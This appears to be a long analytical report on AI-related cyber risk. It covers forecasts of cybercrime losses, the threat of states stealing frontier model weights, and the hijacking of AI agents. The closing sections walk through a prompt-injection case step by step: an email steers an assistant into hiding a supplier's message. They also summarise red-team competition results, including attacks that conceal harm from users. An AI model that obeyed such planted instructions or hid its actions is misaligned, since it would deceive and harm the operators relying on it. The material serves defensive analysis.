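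The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert gave it a 15 per cent chance by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 per cent. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen. On that view, a pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help is an AI catastrophe, although many people would call it a biological one. The institute does not report how much of the total risk comes from hackers, so we can't use these forecasts to rank hacking against other AI dangers.

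### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

The panel's cybercrime forecasts are easier to check, because the FBI publishes the total each year. The median expert's forecasts of losses reported to the FBI, in billions of dollars, were:

| AI progress by 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid | 31 | 50 | 70 |

In the rapid scenario, the experts also gave a one-in-four chance to losses of $93 billion or more in 2031. Their median forecast for that year is $24 billion, or 52 per cent, higher than in the slow scenario, which is a rough estimate of the losses faster AI progress would add. This estimate excludes any losses AI contributes to in the slow scenario, where criminals still have capable AI assistants.

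The median expert expects cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI progress is rapid. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or by about 27 per cent a year. If that rate continued, losses would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The median forecasts for that year, $46 billion and $70 billion, imply growth of about 14 and 22 per cent a year.

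These are also mostly forecasts of fraud. The daily.dev summary of the FBI's figures, *FBI says cybercrime losses hit record $20.87B in 2025*, attributes 85 per cent of the losses to cyber-enabled fraud, including $8.6 billion from investment scams. Forecasters also expected deception to drive much of the growth, through faked voices, faked videos and messages written for each victim. A scammer who clones a grandson's voice to ask for money uses AI to commit a crime, but doesn't need to break into any computer. Large losses in 2031 would therefore support the view that criminals with AI do serious financial harm, but would be almost no evidence of whether attackers had hijacked AI systems or stolen models.

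Combining the slow and rapid forecasts would require weighting each scenario by its probability, but the panel's earlier answers may not supply those probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, pointed out that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match to reality. A forecaster might be sure that 30 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario without giving rapid progress a 30 per cent chance. The institute had reported the answers as probabilities that a scenario would come true, and it agreed to correct its account of a related point.

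### The insurers' worst case

Insurers worry most about attacks that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to hackers. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay $25 million. If one piece of malware hits either all of the companies or none, the average cost is still $10 million, but in one year in a hundred the insurer must pay $1 billion.

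In 2025, CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, and Munich Re, which insures other insurers, surveyed 93 cybersecurity experts. The questions were mainly about widespread malware and failures of cloud services, the rented computers on which many companies run their business. Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* reports that most of the experts thought severe malware could infect a quarter of the world's systems, but might fully compromise only 15 per cent. None expected an attack to compromise more than half.

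Insurance Journal reports from the same survey that the experts would find a 10 per cent infection rate surprising and a 25 per cent rate truly shocking, so the 25 per cent figure is closer to an outer limit than a forecast. The experts would not have been surprised by another outbreak on the scale of WannaCry, which reached about 200,000 computers in 2017.

They also judged that installing software fixes promptly, dividing networks into separate parts and keeping backups could, when done well, cut a company's chance of being affected by a widespread malware attack by 50 to 80 per cent, and the resulting cost by a similar amount. If both reductions applied in full, the company's expected loss would fall by 75 to 96 per cent. These are expert judgements, not experimental results, and they don't cover what the measures cost. But they suggest that ordinary security work could prevent a large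 share of the harm, whether or not the attackers use AI.

AI itself was a smaller part of the survey. The experts' biggest near-term concern was the growing number of connected devices, such as factory sensors and smart fridges. They thought language models were already having an effect, and expected artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do intellectual work as well as people, to become a greater concern in five or more years. Ethan Spangler, CyberCube's lead economist, told Insurance Journal that attackers were using language models to improve their own abilities, and that no rogue AI was behind the attacks. This was a fair description of criminals' use of AI in 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems without a hacker directing them.

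### What executives and other risk specialists fear

Cyber incidents rank first among business risks in the Allianz Risk Barometer, by a wide margin. In October and November 2025, Allianz (2026) surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories, including its business customers, insurance brokers and its own risk specialists. Each chose an industry they knew well and named up to three of its most important risks for the year ahead. Cyber incidents received 42 per cent of responses, and AI, which had ranked tenth the year before, received 32 per cent.

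Both categories cover more than attacks. In its presentation of the results, Allianz defines cyber incidents to include crime, computer network failures, data breaches, and fines and penalties, so a faulty software update that grounds an airline could count. Although AI ranks high, close to half of respondents told Allianz that it brings their industry more benefits than risks, and only a fifth thought the opposite.

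The World Economic Forum, the organisation behind the annual Davos meeting, asks about threats to the whole world. Its survey covers more than 1,300 experts, according to a library summary, *The Global Risks Report 2026 21th edition, inside report* (2026). IFLScience's *These are the biggest threats facing the world in 2025* quotes the previous edition's definition of a global risk, which requires harm to a significant share of, for example, the world's economic output or population. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) and the Allianz survey give these rankings:

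| Survey | Whose losses | Period | Cyber risk | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz | Companies in the respondent's chosen industry | Year ahead | 1st | 2nd |
| World Economic Forum | The world | 2026 | 9th | 8th |
| World Economic Forum | The world | To 2028 | 6th | 30th |
| World Economic Forum | The world | To 2036 | 8th | 5th |

A difference in the questions helps explain AI's fall from 8th to 30th and rise to 5th. For 2026, respondents chose a single top risk, and only 4 per cent chose AI. For the longer periods, the Forum ranked risks by their severity scores. A risk that worries a small minority a great deal and most people little can rank high on the first measure and low on the second. The Forum suggests that respondents see harm from AI as distant, or as part of other risks such as war and disinformation. The second explanation fits better, because a wholly distant risk would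 be unlikely to reach eighth place for 2026.

The Forum's separate *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, which draws on executives, cybersecurity leaders and representatives of civil society, gives more detail on how organisations use AI. According to *WEF - Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), a summary by the Italian telecoms company Gruppo TIM, 87 per cent of respondents identify weaknesses related to AI as the fastest-rising threat, though the fastest-rising threat isn't necessarily the largest. Companies also told the Forum how they check an AI tool's security before they start using it: 40 per cent review it periodically, 24 per cent check it once, and about a third have no process for checking it. These answers support the view that many organisations will be easy targets for hijacking, but they don't show how much damage a hijacker could do.

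Security chiefs report similar difficulties with AI agents. The venture fund Team8 surveyed about 110 of them, and Claims Journal reports that nearly 40 per cent called protecting agents an unsolved problem. Nearly a quarter said their companies had suffered an AI-powered attack in the previous year. Team8 thinks the true share is higher, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. For the same reason, companies could also overcount, by blaming AI for a convincing email that a person wrote.

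### Why companies rank cyber risk higher than the world does

A company and the world can suffer very different losses from the same attack. If hackers close an online shop for a week, the shop loses a week's sales, but the world loses much less because customers may buy the same goods elsewhere. A fraud victim loses all the money the criminal takes, even though most of the wealth still exists. Conversely, a company that leaks its customers' medical records may pay a modest fine while the customers bear most of the harm. Business surveys will tend to give too much weight to attacks that hurt the company more than the world, and too little to attacks that mostly hurt people outside the company.

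Asking respondents to choose three risks also favours common problems. Almost every company depends on computers, so respondents in very different industries can all choose cyber incidents, while a bank and a farm are less likely to agree about drought. An attack that would set each of a million firms back by a few days' work can therefore top a business list but rank below war or a pandemic on a list of threats to humanity. Executives and global risk specialists can give these different rankings even if they agree on how often hackers will strike and how much each attack will cost.

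Many of the organisations behind these surveys profit from concern about cyber risk. Munich Re sells cyber insurance, and it describes the results of its *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026), which had more than 9,500 respondents, as evidence of "strong potential for cyber insurance". Nearly nine in ten senior executives in that survey said their companies lacked adequate protection, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Threats Intensify* (2026). Munich Re values the market at $15 billion and sees ample room for profitable growth, Araullo (2026) reports in *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage*. Team8 invests in cybersecurity firms. The World Economic Forum produced its cybersecurity report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services, according to CADE's *The World Economic Forum has released its Global Cybersecurity Outlook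 2026* (2026), and a representative of Zurich Insurance Group sits on the advisory board for the Forum's *Global Risks Report*.

These interests are a reason to distrust the companies' broad claims that customers need more protection, but they don't explain the rankings well. Insurers also sell cover against fire and storms, yet Allianz's respondents put natural catastrophes fifth and fire ninth.

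## The argument from stolen models

The case for ranking model theft among the gravest near-term risks depends on four premises:

1. A copy of the weights gives the thief the model's abilities without the developer's safeguards, and the developer has no power to withdraw access.
2. Capable states want such copies.
3. Developers cannot yet reliably stop them.
4. The theft causes serious harm that would not have happened anyway.

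All four premises have to be true. Someone who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the argument only a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) presents the argument as a scenario of AI's near future. In early 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of a fictional US company's leading model, and China uses the copy to narrow the American lead. The scenario shows how the argument's premises fit together, but it isn't evidence for any of them because the events are fictional.

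### What a copy gives the thief

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) argues that a thief who has the weights can skip the training and needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit, and computers to run the model. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights because many employees need to know it and it takes up little space. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights.

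Running a model is cheap compared with training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cites an estimate that running a model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. At that price, $5 pays for roughly 750,000 words.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes people using Claude models in cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case. It could do so because the models ran on systems it could monitor, and it couldn't monitor a stolen copy on someone else's machines. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage a developer to deploy its models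 safely.

Two Anthropic products show how much can depend on safeguards outside the weights. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 is available only by invitation because of its skill at cyberattacks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, the two have identical weights, but Fable has broader filters. Anyone who copied Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos.

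One objection is that the developer keeps improving its model after a theft, while the thief doesn't get the engineers who know how to do that. A later RAND study on protecting this knowledge notes that it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This limits how long the stolen copy stays valuable, but the copy is no less capable on the day of the theft, and a thief who needs it for one operation may not care that a better model will exist next year.

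### Why states would want one

The public evidence that states want frontier weights is mostly about motive. In 2023, Nevo said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. By September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, was naming individual American models as threats. He cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

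Chen's article shows that the head of a major intelligence service considers these two models important, though he didn't accuse anyone of using either one against China or discuss China's own intentions. Such a service would have reason to want a copy for defense as well as offense, because it could find out which weaknesses the model can detect in its own country's systems.

Codebreaking is another motive for stealing models. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that US officials disclosed that the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. However, a joint statement by the NSA and other US officials described the risk to encryption as neither immediate nor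 widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. A spy agency might also find it easier to steal the codebreaking software, or a written account of how it works, than the model that helped produce it.

States may not need to steal models, though. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it has already seen coordinated, sophisticated efforts to misuse its systems for espionage. A government that can open accounts under false names gets much of the benefit of a frontier model without the difficult break-in needed to steal its weights.

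Anthropic answers that these easier routes are closing. According to the blogger's commentary, it expects stricter customer checks, limits on accounts that store no data, and defences against distillation to make unrestricted use of a model more expensive, and theft more attractive by comparison. This is a prediction about incentives rather than a report of attempted thefts, but it implies that blocking false accounts could lead to more attempts to steal the weights.

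### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of whether developers can stop a state uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*. To build it, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials who specialise in information security. They listed ways an attacker could get at the weights, from stolen passwords to bribed employees, and looked for evidence that attackers had used each one. They also kept some ways that had no public evidence of use, for example when most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely to work.

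Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct routes. The experts estimated whether each of five classes of attacker could carry out each one. RAND then described five levels of security, one for each class:

| Level | Attackers a developer at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
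| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The top two levels differ in how much a state is willing to spend on one target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers at the highest level as institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. A developer could withstand a foreign intelligence service's routine attacks and still have its model weights stolen if that service made them a top priority.

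The levels don't give a probability of theft. The estimates of what attackers can do are rounded averages of experts' opinions, and RAND says most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. It also describes the classes of attacker as points on a continuum, so a company just below SL3 may be almost as secure as one just above it.

### How secure the developers are

Anthropic is unusually open about which attackers it can't stop. Its "ASL-3" safeguards cover all its most capable models and include both filters against misuse and protection for the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the security part should protect against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes three groups:

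- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new kinds of attack or by recruiting its staff
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can develop attacks using software flaws that nobody has yet fixed
- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access, and includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. The word is misleading, because an engineer with no particular talent for espionage could qualify.

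Anthropic widened this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, so excluding them made little difference to the risks the standard was meant to address. Even if that is right about the risk of novices making weapons, it is less reassuring about espionage, where recruiting one employee with enough access is sufficient to steal a model.

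By August 2026 little had changed. Anthropic said that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and that no leading developer had reached that standard. In December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify it. Gupta writes that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at SL3.

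The exact rating is uncertain, but that doesn't affect the conclusion that a determined state could defeat these defences. Anthropic has a commercial reason to claim the opposite, so its admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings. There is less evidence about other developers. Bengio and colleagues found that some had committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment on security at all. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although this was becoming less common.

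Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers. The company says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

The main obstacle is the effect on daily work. Rosen says that resisting attacks by a capable state would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access, which could slow development. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not put as much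 effort into the physical security such a system would need.

The schedule is tight even if this work goes well. Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and it hopes to have met most of its safety goals by the time such models arrive. But its target date for completing "a strong majority" of a broad set of security improvements is July 1, 2027.

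### How a limit on outgoing data buys time

A model's size makes it harder to steal. Anthropic's weights take up several terabytes, and one of the ten security controls that the company lists is a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive parts of its network. The effect is simple to calculate. For a model of one terabyte, or a trillion bytes:

- at 10 megabytes a second, 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours
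- at 100 kilobytes a second, 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

An intruder could finish the faster transfer over a weekend, while the slower one would give the security team almost four months to notice. The cap therefore helps only if someone is watching for unusual traffic and can cut it off. Thieves can also shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first, a problem that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines.

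A tight cap on outgoing data is practical where a developer stores weights, but not where it serves customers. If a token of English text takes about four bytes, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second allows 25,000 tokens a second, enough for only 500 customers at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. A popular service must send far more data, and a thief who controls the server might hide pieces of the weights in the traffic.

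*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that defenders can also make use of this traffic, because a language model's work is predictable enough for a second computer to check whether an answer is one the model would have produced. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began adding digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and these have exposed one rare, harmless fault.

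None of this would stop an employee who copies the weights to a drive and walks out of the building. Anthropic relies on other controls for that, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights. Two employees working together, or one who deceives a colleague, could still get access.

### What has leaked so far

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an outside hacker has stolen a frontier model's weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft of any kind. Gupta's and Daily Sabah's accounts of the Financial Times report, a year later, describe companies vulnerable to theft but mention no actual theft.

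The losses that are public fall into five groups, and most of them involve neither an outside hacker nor weights.

**Leaks by authorised recipients.** RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks it was circulating online. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that someone at a customer with early access had leaked a Mistral model. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so these cases provide little evidence of how well a guarded data centre would withstand an attack.

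In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing the company's trade secrets about the computer systems it uses to train and run AI. The charges concerned technical designs rather than a finished model. Such designs can help a rival build its own model, but they don't let a thief immediately run someone else's.

Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email. An intruder who can read a company's email may learn who has access to valuable systems, but still has to reach the model weights and get them out.

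In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a software flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these models was Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic cut off the access on the day it found out, and nobody took any weights. The case is still worrying because Anthropic learned of it only through an outside tip.

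In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is right, rivals have used distillation to copy parts of frontier models' abilities on a large scale without stealing the weights.

The absence of a confirmed theft is some evidence that developers' defences, or the practical difficulties, have held. But copying a file leaves the original in place, and both the thief and the victim may have reasons to keep quiet. To see how much the silence should matter, suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent belief that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and thinks that such a theft would have a 30 per cent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower the belief to 41 per cent:

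(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

The numbers are invented. If thefts nearly always became public, the same lack of public reports would be much stronger evidence. It is also better evidence about the past than the future, since the models that most interest intelligence services are recent.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because a theft adds only the harm that attackers couldn't have done with free models, paid accounts or other tools.

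Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the biggest problem for this argument. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the best closed models. Moonshot, which developed the open-weight Kimi K3, claims that its model is closer than that on some tasks, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company says Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but admits that it trails the top American models overall.

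A lag of this kind limits how long a theft can cause extra harm. If free models take nine months to match a new closed model, and a thief copies the closed model three months after its release, the theft gives the thief a six-month advantage. After that, anyone can download an equally capable model and could do the same harm without stealing anything.

Six months might be plenty for a state that has already chosen its targets. A gang that sends fraudulent emails would probably not gain enough from using a frontier model instead of a free one to justify the expense and risk of breaking into an AI company. The argument is therefore much stronger for theft by states than for theft by ordinary criminals, whom current defences are also best able to stop.

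Thieves also need computers to run a stolen model, and how many depends on what they want to do with it. At the price RAND cites, an agent that processes 100 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $43 a day to run. Almost anyone could afford one such agent to look for flaws in a target's software. Running 10,000 of them to do AI research would cost about $158 million a year, and the thief would also have to find enough suitable chips. Only a state or a large company could use a stolen model on that scale.

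#### Cheaper ways to get the same help

Someone who wants a frontier model's help can often get it without stealing its weights. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* records tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan break-ins, so the model's owner pays for the computing and the criminal stays anonymous.

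Anthropic has argued that because models are easy to jailbreak, theft adds little to one of its main fears, that novices will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. This fear assumes that many people get access to a model without safeguards. In its May 2025 policy change, the company reasoned that a jailbreak that works on every kind of request was more likely to give them that access than theft. This reasoning is sound unless the thief posts the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, because everyone then has the model without safeguards and no software update can fix it.

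Distillation benefits a rival for longer than a jailbreak does, because the rival keeps the model it trains on the better model's answers. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they produce a real improvement in the rival model's skills, such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. The company replaces much of its model's reasoning with summaries to make the transcripts less useful.

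Anthropic tested this defence by training models on transcripts from its own service. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the summaries clearly reduced how much the trained models improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes the defence as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it. At the time of the report, the defence applied only to Fable 5.

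Distillation is a good substitute for stealing a model's weights if the aim is to build a competitive coding assistant, but a worse one for obtaining abilities that the developer has deliberately blocked. A rival who sends dangerous requests to Fable 5 will mostly get refusals, while a thief with the weights could get the answers.

#### Models that the public can't use

Developers now keep some of their most capable models from the public, which weakens the objection about free models. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* links Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In August 2026, Anthropic also disclosed an internal system called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said Model 2 was one of many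 exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

Comparisons between free models and publicly available closed ones leave out unreleased models. If a thief copied a model three months before its release, and free models caught up nine months after its release, the thief's advantage would last a year instead of nine months. If the developer never released the model, outsiders might not know what they had to catch up with.

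The size of the gap is unclear. The blogger who commented on Anthropic's report thinks GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, but offers no measurements. If the blogger is right, stealing Mythos 5 in late 2026 would give a hacker very little. But if Mythos 5 is well ahead in finding software flaws, the hacker could use it to attack systems before their owners have had time to repair them.

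The value of a stolen model also depends on which dangerous ability it has. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only level 2 security for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even though it says a leak could be "highly damaging". It recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, because a thief might use one to build even better systems that nobody could defend against.

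A short lead could matter most if the stolen model speeds up AI research. With most abilities, a nine-month advantage ends when everyone else catches up. But if the thief can use those nine months to improve the stolen model, the advantage may last longer or even grow. This is the least tested part of the argument, since it assumes that such a model exists and that the thief has enough computers to use it for research. The thief would also be competing with the original developer, which has the same model and a head start.

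DeepMind adds that level 4 security works only if the whole field adopts it. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 27 per cent. If one developer spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 20 per cent, and it may fall less if thieves turn to the other two.

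## The argument from hijacked and poisoned systems

An attacker can profit from a model without having a copy of it. If a company lets an AI agent use its email and files and make payments, a thief only has to change what the agent does. The argument that this could cause large-scale harm is that agents have this access, they can't reliably tell their operator's instructions from other text they read, and many organisations depend on a few models, so a single flaw could hurt all of them at once.

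Experiments leave little doubt that attackers can hijack agents. It is much less certain that one flaw would do wide harm.

### How an email can redirect an assistant

Suppose a garden centre uses an AI assistant to sort its email, and the owner asks each morning for a summary of anything urgent. A prompt injection could work like this:

1. The software around the model assembles one long text, containing the garden centre's standing instructions, the owner's request and the new emails.
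2. One email looks like an advert for flowerpots, but it includes a sentence addressed to AI assistants. The sentence asks them to mark messages from the seed supplier as read and leave them out of any summary.
3. The model works out what to write next from the text as a whole. If it treats the advert's sentence as an instruction, it writes a command to mark the supplier's message as read.
4. The mail software runs the command, because the assistant has permission to do this.
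5. The owner reads a tidy summary and doesn't learn that the supplier has cancelled the spring delivery.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into an input such as a web form. Developers can stop it with a type of query that makes the database treat anything in the form as data. They can't do the same with a language model because it processes instructions and data in the same way, as one of the Delphi experts also noted.

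Developers can mark outside text as data, filter out suspicious messages, or train a model to give priority to its operator. David C sees these defenses as attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't contain. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

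### What limits the damage

A hijacked assistant can only do what its operator allows. David C advises designers to assume that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the garden centre, the worst case grows with each permission:

| What the assistant may do | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|
| Read new mail and summarise it for the owner | A false or incomplete summary |
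| Also file and delete mail | Lost messages |
| Also send mail to anyone | Copies of private mail, and messages in the garden centre's name |
| Also pay invoices | Money, up to the payment limit |

Even the case in the first row could cause harm if the owner acts on a false summary. Agents that control a web browser are near the bottom of the table because, as Anthropic points out, they can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

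Permissions can also allow more than their names suggest. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Miggo found in Google's assistant, Gemini. An outsider could send a user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the user later asked about their schedule, Gemini wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which the outsider could read in many company set-ups. In those set-ups, permission to create an event had the same effect as permission to send data to a stranger. Google has since fixed the flaw.

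### What the competitions found

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents powered by 22 frontier models. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Participants competed for $171,800 by trying to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

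Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers achieved every type of violation. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for instructions that the attacker typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. These results support the claim that agents are most vulnerable to text they come across while working, although the tools and data were simulated.

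The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single try produced violations for 20 to 60 per cent of the target behaviours, and ten tries produced them for nearly 100 per cent on most models. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these figures reflect the success rate of a practised attacker rather than that of a typical hostile email.

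*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition that added a requirement to hide the damage. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

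Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. But the success rates also include many failed drafts. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. A low success rate per attempt can therefore mean that a working attack is hard to find but fairly reliable once found.

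### How current models perform

The newest models are harder to hijack, at least with the attacks devised so far. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases on the first attempt and in 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 5.5 per cent of cases against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

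For agents that use a browser, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. VentureBeat had put the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser at about 31 per cent before safeguards. The Opus 5 result is for Anthropic's own software, so some of the improvement may come from safeguards around the model.

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that this isn't the probability of a real breach. This lower figure doesn't contradict the 20.0 per cent, because the two tests used different attacks and the higher figure allows 15 tries.

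The number of tries matters a great deal. An earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, found that one strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and 100 attempts 63 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time:

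1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ = 0.992

The actual figure is much lower, which suggests that some scenarios were far easier to attack than others. An attacker who can choose among many targets would look for the easy ones.

An agent's vulnerability to hijacking also depends on its task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6 per cent when attackers had 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced that rate only to 57.1 per cent. A company that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of letting the model control a desktop.

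#### When the attacker is also an AI

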